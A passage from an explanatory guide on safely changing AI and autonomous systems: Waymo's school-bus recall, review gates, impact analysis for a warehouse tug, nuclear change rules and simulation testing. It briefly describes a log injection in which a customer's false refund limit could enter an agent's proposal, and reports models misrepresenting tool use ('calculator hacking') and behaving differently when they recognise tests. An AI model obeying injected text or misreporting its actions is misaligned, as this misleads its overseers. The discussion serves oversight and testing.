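| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars, in stages |
| 20 November | Austin's school district reports 19 violations |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
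| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another Austin school bus |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA in December. Its cars already had a feature meant to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. The fix prioritised staying stopped for the bus over getting out of its way. Waymo says it validated the fix before deployment, but the form doesn't give the criteria.

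The school district soon concluded that the fix had failed. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD's lawyers count 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school travel hours, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined to suspend service.

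Those five violations don't show that the fix failed, though the demand was understandable. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the district's videos end on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix, so any of the five cars could still have had the old software. To settle the question, an investigator needs to know which software each car was running at the time, information NHTSA requested in December.

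Waymo's explanation is also incomplete, and there was probably more than one problem. The recall report links only 12 citations to the fault, which leaves at least 7 of Austin's 19 violations unexplained. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, three months before the faulty release. An Austin official told School Transportation News that some cars did not stop for the bus at all, whereas the recall describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then set off again.

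In December, Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour test with seven of the district's buses. Two or three more violations followed, a district official said in an article on file with the Oregon Legislature.

The violation of 12 January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes a car that stopped correctly and prompted a remote worker to say whether a school bus with active signals was present. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The recalled software fault does not explain that answer. NHTSA's request allows for such causes because it defines the system under investigation to include related equipment and data "on or off the vehicle".

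The rate of violations in Austin seems to have fallen at first. By late January the district's count had risen from 19 to 23, according to Blad, or to at least 24, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. That period had about seven weeks of school, excluding holidays. The earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week would have produced about ten in that time, and at that rate five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in twenty. This is moderate evidence of improvement, provided that Waymo's cars met about as many buses as before.

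Nobody outside the company can check that assumption. Waymo told CBS News that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and do so more safely than human drivers. But "thousands" nationwide is too vague to calculate a rate for Austin, and a comparison with human drivers also requires a count of their encounters with school buses. NHTSA asked for the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

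The fix looks less effective over a longer period. In its November 2026 notice, NHTSA states that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every affected car had the new software. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

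NHTSA's statement means that violations continued after the fix, but not that they became more frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the period afterwards lasted almost a year. Publicity may also have led more people to look for violations. Waymo's months without a citation are encouraging, but they include the summer holidays, and a citation depends on someone recording the car.

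The fix may have cured the fault that Waymo found, but it did not stop Waymo cars from passing school buses. Stating a limit on violations per 1,000 encounters before deployment, and checking against it a few months later, would have shown much more clearly whether the fix worked.

A district police official complained to the Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. A ticket doesn't change a car's configuration, so every car on a faulty release can repeat the same mistake until engineers replace that release.

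### Proposals drafted by AI

AI systems can now do much of this paperwork. A language model agent could sort the tug's 180 stops by aisle, compare them with the lens cleaning dates and draft P31 in a few minutes, but it is harder to decide what else the agent should be allowed to do.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, describe a design for telecommunications networks in which a language model interprets requests, gathers evidence and drafts configuration changes. Separate software and procedures verify each change, check that someone has authorised it, and carry it out. They distinguish systems that only advise, systems that need human approval, and systems that can act by themselves within an authorised scope. They also argue that how automated a network is is a poor guide to whether anyone should trust it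 to make changes. A system might diagnose faults very well but have no reliable way to check its own remedies.

Most systems that researchers have evaluated propose changes but don't make them. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services, and classified each by what it did in its evaluation, not by what its designers eventually intended it to do. Fourteen were copilots, which give advice that a person judges and acts on. Six could gather evidence with tools but couldn't change anything. Only two could make changes, both within tight restrictions.

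The survey also grades the evidence for each system.

| Grade | Evaluation |
|---|---|
| E0 | None; a design or idea |
| E1 | Benchmark data, including deliberately introduced faults |
| E2 | Records of real past incidents, analysed offline |
| E3 | A user study, or use in a real service without proof of better outcomes |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in a live service that measures recovery and harm |

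Neither of the two systems that could make changes had E4 evidence. One had a user study, and the other had results from interactive test environments. An organisation that wants an agent to change live settings therefore can't cite either as proof that doing so improves outcomes. Letting an agent draft proposals requires less proof, because a bad draft still has to pass the gates.

For the tug, the warehouse can enforce the boundary through permissions, as it does for monitoring software, and let the agent write only draft proposals. Telling the agent in its prompt not to change settings would be weaker, because language models don't always follow instructions.

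Some diagnostic steps also change the system, such as restarting a service to see whether a fault disappears. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues give the example of a service mesh, a layer of software that carries traffic between the parts of an online service. They recommend keeping read access and write access separate because engineers can use the same interfaces to inspect the traffic's routes and to alter them.

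A draft by an AI system also lacks whatever information is missing from the logs it was based on. An agent that reads E204 will find 126 false stops and no missed people, and could easily write a persuasive case for a higher threshold. Logs can even contain text aimed at the agent. If a customer tells a chatbot that "the refund limit is now $5,000", an agent reading the conversation later might put that figure into a proposal as company policy.

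Each draft should therefore list the model version, the prompt and the log entries the agent used, so a person can check them. If the warehouse lets an agent draft the next revision of P31, the supervisor still reads the entries it cites, signs the proposal, and decides whether to submit it for review.

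## Why there are four gates, and how to do the first, impact analysis

P31 is now specific enough to test. The warehouse uses four gates, even though one capable engineer could quickly analyse P31, try it out and approve it. Each gate checks something different, and a good result at one is weak evidence about the others.

| Gate | Question | Evidence | Who answers | Error the other gates would probably miss |
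|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | What does the change affect, and which hazards does it alter? | The baseline, a map of dependencies and the list of known hazards | An engineer who knows the whole system | An effect nobody thought to test, such as a safety figure that changes its meaning |
| Simulation | What does the changed system do? | Runs on recorded or modelled conditions | Test engineers | Behaviour nobody predicted, such as late braking for a person who steps out from behind a rack |
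| Independent verification | Does the change meet criteria fixed beforehand? | Tests on data the developers have not used | People who did not work on the proposal | A wrong assumption that the developers built into both the change and its tests |
| Human approval | Should the organisation accept the change and its remaining risk? | The earlier results, the costs and the alternatives | The person accountable for the system's use | A change that meets its criteria but isn't worth the risk |

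### Four checks with one blind spot

Suppose each of four checks misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the share of faults that gets past all four is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, so 16 out of 10,000 faults would reach service. If all four checks miss the same faults, 2,000 would reach service, the same number as with only one check.

Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose every check misses the same 5% of faults. If each check misses 20% of faults overall, it misses about 16% of the rest. If those other misses are independent, 5.06% of all faults get through all four checks. A fifth check with the same weakness only lowers this to 5.01%, so finding out what the four checks have in common is more useful.

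Checks can also catch more faults together than they would if their misses were independent. If one check misses 20% of faults and another misses a completely different 20%, the two together catch every fault. This is a good reason to ask four different questions instead of running a similar test four times.

For the tug, an obvious candidate for a shared blind spot is the people missing from its log because they never caused a stop. If the analyst, tester and verifier all rely on recordings of stops, they will overlook these people, and all three reports will reassure the approver.

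AI reviewers can have the same problem. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), a paper on AI agents that help design computer chips, points out that different agents may share training data or work from the same mistaken specification. Having several models run the same flawed check therefore adds much less confidence than their number suggests. Independence depends on who sets the criteria and which data they use, as well as who runs the test.

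### What each kind of evidence supports

Chip designers face a particularly clear version of this problem because they check the same design with several very different methods. Wang describes an engineer who wants to remove a timing bottleneck from a buffer, a circuit that holds data passing between parts of a chip. When the receiving side pauses, a faulty new version of the buffer accepts data it has no room to store.

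A simulation covers only the sequences that the engineers ran, so one in which the receiving side never pauses would miss a fault that appears only during a pause. A formal proof can cover every sequence within a mathematical model, but it establishes only the property the engineers chose to prove. If they proved that the same number of items leave the buffer as enter it, the contents could still be wrong. A physical analysis of the chip's layout can show that signals arrive in time, but not that they carry the right data.

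The same distinctions apply to the tug.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded frames at 0.70 | Whether the tug would have braked in those frames | Situations that nobody recorded |
| The braking rule, *c* ≥ 0.70 | A higher threshold cannot add frames in which the tug brakes | Whether the tug still brakes often enough |
| Brake test on the warehouse floor | How far the tug travels after it starts to brake | Whether it starts in time |

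Wang's is a position paper with only invented numbers, so it does not show that teams who separate their evidence this way release fewer faults. But the distinctions don't need an experiment to support them, because they follow from what each method examines.

### Keeping the gates from taking too long

The obvious objection to four gates is that they are slow, and AI makes the delay more noticeable. In an example by Wang, a change takes 100 units of time: 20 to write, 10 to coordinate and review, and 70 to verify. If an AI system writes the change 20 times faster, the total falls only to 81.

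Reusing test results that still hold is a better way to save time than merging the gates, which would leave questions unanswered. If only a quarter of the verification needs repeating, and tracking which parts do takes 4 units, the total is 1 + 10 + 4 + 17.5 = 32.5. The saving depends on the change and on a good impact analysis to identify which results still hold. If everything needs repeating, the total is 85, compared with 81 without tracking.

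The warehouse can also adjust the depth of each gate to the risk.

| Gate | Correcting a spelling mistake on the tug's display | Raising the braking threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | Confirm that no other software reads the text | Trace the effects on braking, people and monitoring |
| Simulation | Show the new text on a spare display | Run many recorded and modelled crossings |
| Independent verification | A colleague reads the text | A separate team tests against the limit on missed people |
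| Human approval | The shift supervisor signs | A person with authority over safety decides |

The spelling correction passes through all four gates in perhaps ten minutes, and somebody still answers the question at each one. How much scrutiny a change needs depends on the harm it could do, not the size of the edit. On a chip, changing one line can alter the timing of many distant circuits, while a long rewrite may leave the behaviour unchanged. Someone therefore has to do at least a brief impact analysis before deciding that a change needs only light treatment.

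The early gates also limit how many proposals reach the gates that take more work. If an AI agent files 30 proposals a week and the test engineers can simulate only 10, impact analysis has to turn away at least 20 a week or the queue will keep growing. Proposals that pass impact analysis must still pass the later gates.

Delaying an update can also be dangerous. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the UK defence laboratory Dstl on the safety of autonomous systems, recommend weighing the risk of an update against the risk of not updating. If B12 missed too many people, waiting a month for a perfect analysis of the fix could be the riskier choice. The warehouse could stop the tug in the meantime, but a hospital might not be able to switch off a system its patients depend on.

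### Impact analysis, step by step

An impact analysis has five steps.

1. List every item that changes.
2. Follow the dependencies from those items.
3. Revisit the hazards.
4. Look for interactions with other open proposals.
5. Name the evidence that has lapsed.

For P31, the list of changed items has one line, the braking threshold. The engineer should still compare the complete old and new configurations instead of relying on the proposal's description. A new model version, for example, may arrive with new default settings that its author never mentioned. The list should also include removals, since taking a tool away from an agent can change its behaviour as much as adding one.

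### Following the dependencies

An engineer can trace what depends on the tug's threshold by hand, but software can help in a system with dozens of prompts, agents and tools. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* includes an algorithm that traces dependencies by treating the configuration as a graph, where links show which items depend on which.

Suppose a customer service workflow uses a refund agent, the agent uses a prompt, and someone edits the prompt. The algorithm keeps a list of items whose effects it still has to trace.

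| Step | Item it takes from the list | What happens | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | The prompt's impact state becomes Local | Prompt |
| 1 | Prompt | The agent depends on the prompt, so it becomes Propagated | Agent |
| 2 | Agent | The workflow depends on the agent, so it becomes Propagated | Workflow |
| 3 | Workflow | Nothing depends on the workflow | Empty |

The algorithm stops when the list is empty. An item goes back on the list only if its impact state rises, which can happen at most twice because the state has three possible values. The algorithm therefore stops even if the graph contains a loop, such as two agents that hand work to each other.

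Each type of link has one of four policies, which determines whether the link passes on an effect. "Blocking" and "Warning" both pass the effect on, but only "Blocking" may restrict use of the affected item until someone reassesses it. "Informational" and "None" only keep the link on record. Because the policy depends on the type of link, a tool that looks up opening hours and a tool that issues refunds could get the same treatment. A team would need to define separate types of link to treat refunds more strictly.

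The paper compares this method with checking only the items that depend directly on the change. In a configuration with 13 items and 18 links, the direct check found six of the nine affected items, while the algorithm found all nine. The configuration was deliberately built with indirect dependencies, so the result shows that the algorithm works as intended but doesn't measure how often real teams overlook indirect effects.

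The larger problem is that software can only follow links that someone has recorded. The tug's threshold determines when it begins braking, and therefore where it stops. A map of the tug's software would not include two things that depend on that stopping position. The warehouse's monthly near-miss count includes every stop less than 1 m from a person, and the safety briefing for new staff describes how far away the tug normally stops.

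### Revisiting the hazards

Next, the engineer goes through the list of known hazards and asks whether the change makes any of them more likely or more serious, or creates a new one. For the tug, the main hazard is hitting a person.

The threshold doesn't affect the brakes themselves, but it does affect how close the tug gets to an obstacle before it starts braking. A detector's confidence often rises as an obstacle gets nearer. Suppose that, for a person standing in an aisle, confidence reaches 0.60 at a distance of 6 m and 0.70 at 5 m. Under P31, the tug would then start braking a metre closer to the person.

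The distance it needs to stop is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act, and *a* is the deceleration. At the speed cap of 10 km/h, *v* is 2.78 m/s. The results below use that speed, a delay of 0.3 seconds, and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² with empty carts or 1.0 m/s² with heavy ones.

| Load | Distance needed to stop | Gap to the person at 0.60 | Gap to the person at 0.70 |
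|---|---|---|---|
| Empty carts | 3.4 m | 2.6 m | 1.6 m |
| Heavy carts | 4.7 m | 1.3 m | 0.3 m |

With heavy carts, P31 would leave a gap of 30 cm. A test with empty carts would miss this, so the engineer adds heavy loads to the list of conditions to simulate.

Bloomfield and colleagues note that a change to a machine-learning component may require extra protection elsewhere in the system. Here, a speed cap of 8 km/h would shorten the stopping distance with heavy carts to 3.1 m and leave a gap of 1.9 m at a threshold of 0.70. The cap would also slow every trip, and because it would change a second item, it would need its own analysis and tests. The engineer records it as an alternative for the approver to consider.

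This calculation covers a person whom the detector eventually recognises. It can't show how many people would never reach 0.70. Such gaps are common in machine learning, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest compensating with more testing and a limited first deployment when the full impact is hard to determine. The engineer should therefore write "unknown" for anything the analysis can't determine, and turn each unknown into a question for simulation.

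### Other proposals and lapsed evidence

P31 is still the only open proposal. If someone also proposed a higher speed cap, the engineer would have to analyse the two together, because both would reduce the gap between the tug and a person.

Different versions of the system may also interact. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a gradual update leaves several versions in operation at once. If the warehouse had two tugs and gave one of them the new threshold, staff could get used to the tug that stops earlier and then step in front of the other.

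The last step is to decide which existing test results still apply. Wang asks separately whether a result is genuine, adequate for its purpose, and still current. A genuine report of an excellent test can be out of date if something the result depended on has changed.

| Evidence from B12 | Status under P31 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the tug travels after it starts braking | Current | The brakes, speed cap and loads are the same |
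| Detector 4.1's confidence on recorded frames | Current | The threshold does not affect the detector's output |
| Share of people for whom the tug brakes in time | Lapsed | The share depends on the threshold |
| Monthly near-miss count | Current as history, but unsuitable for comparison | The threshold affects which events enter the count |

Wang's rule is to treat a result as lapsed if any chain of dependencies connects it to the change, unless someone can give a specific reason why the result still holds. The rule is safe only if the map of dependencies is complete. When in doubt, the engineer should repeat the test.

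The near-miss count is the easiest of these to overlook because its definition stays the same. Under P31, some stops that used to end 1.3 m from a person would end 0.3 m away and enter the count. But the tug would no longer stop for a person whose detection confidence never rises above 0.65, so those encounters would drop out of the count. Suppose a year's log on B12 contains 20 near misses, and the confidence never reached 0.70 in six of them. Losing those six would lower the count by 30%, even though the tug would now drive on in those situations.

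The count could rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger, and neither result would show whether the aisles had become safer. The warehouse needs a measurement that does not depend on the threshold, such as distances from ceiling cameras. It also needs to start measuring while B12 is in service, or it will have nothing to compare the new figures with. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend identifying the necessary evidence early because some of it may be difficult to obtain after the change.

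### When a change needs outside permission

Some changes affect safety so much that the organisation should not approve them on its own. The federal rule 10 CFR 50.59 gives US nuclear power stations a well-developed test for identifying such changes (current text in eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*).

The starting point is the station's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and procedures and analyses possible accidents. The station may make a change without prior permission if the change requires no amendment to the technical specifications in its licence and meets none of eight criteria. It needs a licence amendment if the change would:

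1. make an accident already analysed more frequent
2. make equipment important to safety more likely to malfunction
3. make the consequences of an analysed accident worse
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction worse
5. make a new type of accident possible
6. allow safety equipment to malfunction with a result that nobody has analysed
7. exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material
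8. depart from the method of analysis behind the safety report.

The first four apply only if the increase is "more than minimal". Under an older version of the rule, the test was whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question". NRC (1999), a paper from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a staff proposal to drop that term and allow minimal increases.

Several features of the rule would be useful for AI systems. It covers procedures as well as equipment, including the operator actions and response times assumed in the analysis, so a similar rule for the tug would cover the staff safety briefing. It also requires a written evaluation explaining why a change does not need permission, which an engineer would struggle to write if they simply hadn't found a problem.

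The criterion about methods guards against switching to an easier test, which could make a worse model look acceptable. Under the nuclear rule, a departure from the established method can itself require permission, unless the new results are conservative or essentially the same, or the regulator has approved the new method for that purpose. An AI team could likewise require a separate decision before anyone changes a benchmark or an acceptance limit.

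The rule has two weaknesses as a model. It does not define "minimal", and it compares each new change with an analysis that already includes earlier ones. If ten changes each made an accident 5% more frequent and each passed as minimal, the accident would become about 63% more frequent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). An organisation that adopts the test should also compare each proposal with a fixed earlier baseline, so that small increases cannot add up unnoticed.

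The NRC proposed in July 2026 to let stations support their answers with calculated risks, such as the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, this route would be optional and supplement the existing safety analysis. Stations that used an approved programme for checking their models could also make some changes of analysis method without prior approval. The agency aimed to have a final rule ready for the commission's review around the end of 2026 or early 2027. Calculated risks could make "minimal" less a matter of opinion, but only where someone can estimate them credibly. The warehouse has no such estimate for missed people.

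The EU's AI Act has a comparable test for "substantial modification". No nuclear rule applies to a warehouse tug, but testing P31 against the eight criteria still gives a clear answer. Nobody knows how many more people the tug would fail to detect, so the engineer can't justify calling the increase minimal. If the warehouse adopted a similar test, P31 would need permission from outside the site, perhaps from the company's safety department.

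The engineer gives the findings to the shift supervisor, who adds them to P31, creating revision 3. The impact field now lists the shorter gap to people, the near-miss count and the staff briefing instead of "not assessed". The number of additional people the tug would miss is marked "unknown", with a request to estimate it in simulation.

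## Simulating the change before it touches the live system

The impact analysis of P31 did not establish how many more people the tug would miss at a threshold of 0.70. Engineers should find out before the tug runs with that threshold near staff. They have four main ways to try a changed configuration without giving it control of the live system.

| Method | What it needs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
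| Replay | Recorded inputs, and the running state at the time | What would have happened after the changed system acted differently |
| Closed-loop simulation | A model of the surroundings that reacts to the system | Anything the model leaves out or gets wrong |
| Digital twin | A model of one real installation, with regular data from it | Changes in the installation since the last update |
| Shadow running | Live inputs, and a second copy of the system with its outputs disconnected | How people and equipment would respond to those outputs |

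### Replay

In a replay, engineers run the changed configuration on recorded inputs to see what it does. This is easy for P31 because the threshold doesn't affect the detector. A test engineer takes the confidence that the detector recorded during each of the 180 stops and looks for frames at 0.70 or above. Of the 126 false stops, 49 include such a frame and would still occur. In the replay, the new threshold therefore cuts false stops by 61%, from 63 to about 25 per 1,000 hours. Under the proposal's own criterion, more than 63 remaining false stops would have refuted it, so the replay does not refute it.

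The genuine stops are harder to interpret. In 5 of the 54, the confidence never reached 0.70, so the new threshold would not have stopped the tug at that point. But the recording can't show whether the tug would have hit anyone. B12 braked at 0.60, so every later frame was recorded while the tug was slowing down. With the higher threshold, the tug would have kept its speed and come closer, and the detector might have reached 0.70 in time, or the person might have jumped aside.

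The count of false stops has the same problem. A tug that ignored a reflection at 0.65 would have driven nearer to it and might have braked for it a metre later, so 49 is the minimum number of false stops.

A replay is reliable only until the changed system acts differently from the original. This matters a great deal in a conversation. If a chatbot with a new prompt asks for an order number instead of offering a refund as it did before, the customer's recorded "thank you" no longer makes sense. The problem hardly matters for software that sorts incoming post, since its decisions don't affect the next letter.

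Research on self-driving cars suggests how much this matters. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published scores from two benchmarks. In NAVSIM, other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does, while in Bench2Drive they react to it. Across seven driving systems, the distance between the planned and recorded paths had no significant correlation with Bench2Drive scores. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise found almost no correlation for older replay scores.

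NAVSIM's own score, which penalises collisions and leaving the road, did much better. Its rank correlation with the reactive score was 0.90 across eight systems, where 1 would mean an identical order. The collision component alone reached only 0.45, partly because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. The system with the best collision score came third in the replay and fifth in the reactive benchmark. The sample is small, and because both benchmarks are simulations, the comparison doesn't show how well either predicts driving on real roads.

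### Closed-loop simulation

A closed-loop simulator for the tug works in short steps. It draws what the camera would see, the detector outputs its confidence, and the braking rule determines whether the tug brakes. The simulator then moves the tug and the people forward a fraction of a second and draws the next picture. If the tug fails to brake, the next picture shows the person closer, information the replay lacked.

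Engineers can also create dangerous situations without endangering anyone, and run 20,000 crossings that would take decades to collect in the warehouse.

The weakness of simulation is that someone has to invent the surroundings, which may be unrealistic. Bloomfield and colleagues mention simulations with blocky images, moving trees and impossibly fast pedestrians. They suggest using several simulations of different fidelity and building test cases from known incidents so that the tests include difficult situations.

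To simulate a chatbot's surroundings, teams often use another language model to play its customers. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail service tasks. The chatbot's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the chatbot's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

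*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulators and found that the simulators created an "easy mode" that inflated success rates. The simulators also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real users expressed dissatisfaction. A team that tests a new refund prompt only on simulated customers should therefore expect more complaints than the simulation produced.

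### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model of one particular installation that engineers update as the installation changes. A twin of a warehouse, for example, has the racks where they stand today, whereas an ordinary simulator might model a typical warehouse.

Telecommunications companies are strongly interested in digital twins because a bad setting can disrupt service for many customers. *Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (2026) describes how the twins fit into specifications from 3GPP, the body that sets standards for mobile networks. Management software requests a scenario, and the twin service sets up the model, loads data from the real network, runs the simulation and returns a report. Operators could use this to check an energy-saving policy or a risky configuration change before altering the network.

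A twin is useful only while it matches the installation. *ISAC in 3GPP* (2026), a paper on mobile networks that also sense their surroundings, argues that a detailed but stale twin may be less useful than a coarser one with reliable updates. If the warehouse moves a rack on Monday and the twin receives the new position on Friday, any blind-corner tests run in between use the old aisle layout. A twin should also take its settings from the running state, because a copy of the baseline would hide any drift.

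Engineers can check a digital twin by using it to predict the effect of a change, then making the change and measuring the result. *Network Digital Twin for Route Optimization in 5G/B5G Transport Slicing* (2025) did this for network delays after a route change. Costa, Zhou and Granelli (2025), in *A Network Digital Twin of a 5G Private Network*, compared a twin with measurements from a real 5G laboratory network. Both papers report high accuracy, but on experimental networks, which are probably easier to model than commercial ones.

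### Shadow running

In shadow running, a second copy of the software, with the proposed change, receives the tug's live camera frames and records when it would brake, while B12 drives. This tests the change in current conditions and can reveal practical faults, such as slow responses on the tug's own computer.

But the tug still follows B12, so once the two copies disagree, the second copy's inputs reflect B12's decision rather than its own. Shadow running also adds little for P31. A higher threshold can't add braking, so the test could only list stops that B12 made and the new threshold would have skipped. Shadow running would be more useful for a new detector, which might find people the old one missed. It counts as E3 evidence on the scale from Zhao and colleagues, one grade below evidence of better outcomes.

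In shadow mode, the agent's outputs must be completely disconnected from the live system. A customer service agent that can still issue refunds isn't in shadow mode, even if it is labeled that way in its settings file. The team has to replace its tools with stand-ins that return realistic answers and change nothing.

### How well simulations have predicted real results

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 compared simulated results with real ones, and their findings differ widely.

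In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving systems in a model car on indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the tests in a simulator. One system was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other was modular, with separate parts for detecting obstacles, planning and control. In a third, "mixed reality" version of the tests, the real car drove on a real floor while software inserted simulated objects into its sensor readings.

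| Test | Failures with the real car | In simulation | In mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, harder obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, harder obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator was wrong in both directions. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight real runs, so its failures came from errors in detecting obstacles. The simulated sensor readings had made detection too easy. The researchers did only a small number of runs with a toy-sized car, but detection is also the tug's weak point.

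*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much stronger correlation between real and simulated results for driving than for a four-legged robot. When real driving events were compared with simulated reconstructions of them, the correlation was above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the lane's centre, across 138 events at intersections and 75 on curves. For the robot, the correlation between real and simulated errors in walking speed was only 0.07 across 200 tests.

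The authors use simulation to get more from a limited number of real tests. With *n* paired tests, *k* extra simulated ones and a correlation of ρ between real and simulated results, the variance of the estimated average falls by a fraction ρ²*k*/(*n* + *k*). With a very large *k*, 100 real tests become as informative as about 530 if the correlation is 0.9, but only about 130 if it is 0.5. The authors caution that the method estimates averages and may not capture safety-critical cases, which would include a missed person.

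The driving comparison used the same driving software in the car and the simulator, so it shows that the simulator could reproduce an existing system. But evaluating a proposed change requires predicting how the changed system will behave.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether simulation could predict a new model's behaviour after release. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its reply to one of the user's messages, and had a newer model write that reply instead. They counted how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then measured the same rates after the newer model's release. Because they generated only one reply per conversation, they never had to use a recorded user message that responded to something the new model hadn't written. For GPT-5.4, they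 fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but after a post-release update to their software.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation's forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several releases. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 7. The researchers could also compare the simulation with a set of deliberately difficult prompts in 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

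However, in a preregistered test, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did not beat the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

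Replaying real conversations also helps because language models can often recognise a test and may behave differently in one. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

### Checking the simulator against the current baseline

Williams and colleagues also simulated the model already in service to find the source of their errors, having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations. Any difference from its real behaviour had to come from either the simulation or chance. Inaccuracy in the simulation explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

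The warehouse can do the same with B12 before it simulates P31. If the simulator produces 118 false stops where the log has 126, the difference is well within ordinary variation. If it produces 40, the simulated pictures are probably too clean, and there is little reason to trust its results for 0.70 either. Before running the comparison, the engineer decides how large a difference is acceptable.

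Cases where the detector misses a person are harder to check because the log contains none. On a closed floor, engineers can place a padded dummy in front of the tug and record the detector's confidence at each distance. The simulator should reproduce these readings closely, especially those between 0.60 and 0.70, which matter most for P31.

A simulator can be accurate in one condition and wrong in another. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that their simulated car turned too tightly by 45% on left turns but only 14% on right turns, perhaps because it had been calibrated on right turns. The tests should therefore be repeated in poor light and for people in dark clothing.

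Even a good match with B12 doesn't prove that the simulator can predict a change, since two errors may cancel out. For example, the simulated people might be too easy to see and walk too fast. If the warehouse has records from an earlier baseline, the engineer can test whether the simulator predicts the difference between that baseline and B12.

### Recording the result

A simulator has its own settings, and a result like "22 missed people" means little without them. The test engineer attaches an entry like this to the proposal revision.

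| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configurations | P31 revision 3, and B12 for comparison |
| Simulator | Version 2.3, with the digest of its settings file |
| Crossings | Set 7: 15,000 in daylight and 5,000 in poor light |
| Behaviour of people | Half pause when they notice the tug; the rest keep walking |
| Loads | Half empty carts, half heavy |
| Random seed | 4,117 |
| Check against B12 | Within the limits set beforehand |
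| Not modelled | Dirty lens, groups of people |

The random seed is the number the simulator uses to generate chance events, and it lets someone else repeat the run exactly. If the simulator changes, the engineer has to rerun B12 as well as the proposal. Otherwise, a difference between their results could come from the new simulator.

### Revision 3 fails and revision 4 passes

The engineer runs B12 and revision 3 through the same 20,000 crossings. A quarter of these are in poor light, to match the share of hours the tug spends in poor light according to its log. The last column of the table gives the result for a later revision.

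| | B12 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 in daylight, otherwise 0.60 |
| Missed in daylight | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Missed in poor light | 3 | 17 | 3 |
| Total missed | 4 | 22 | 8 |
| Missed per 1,000 crossings | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

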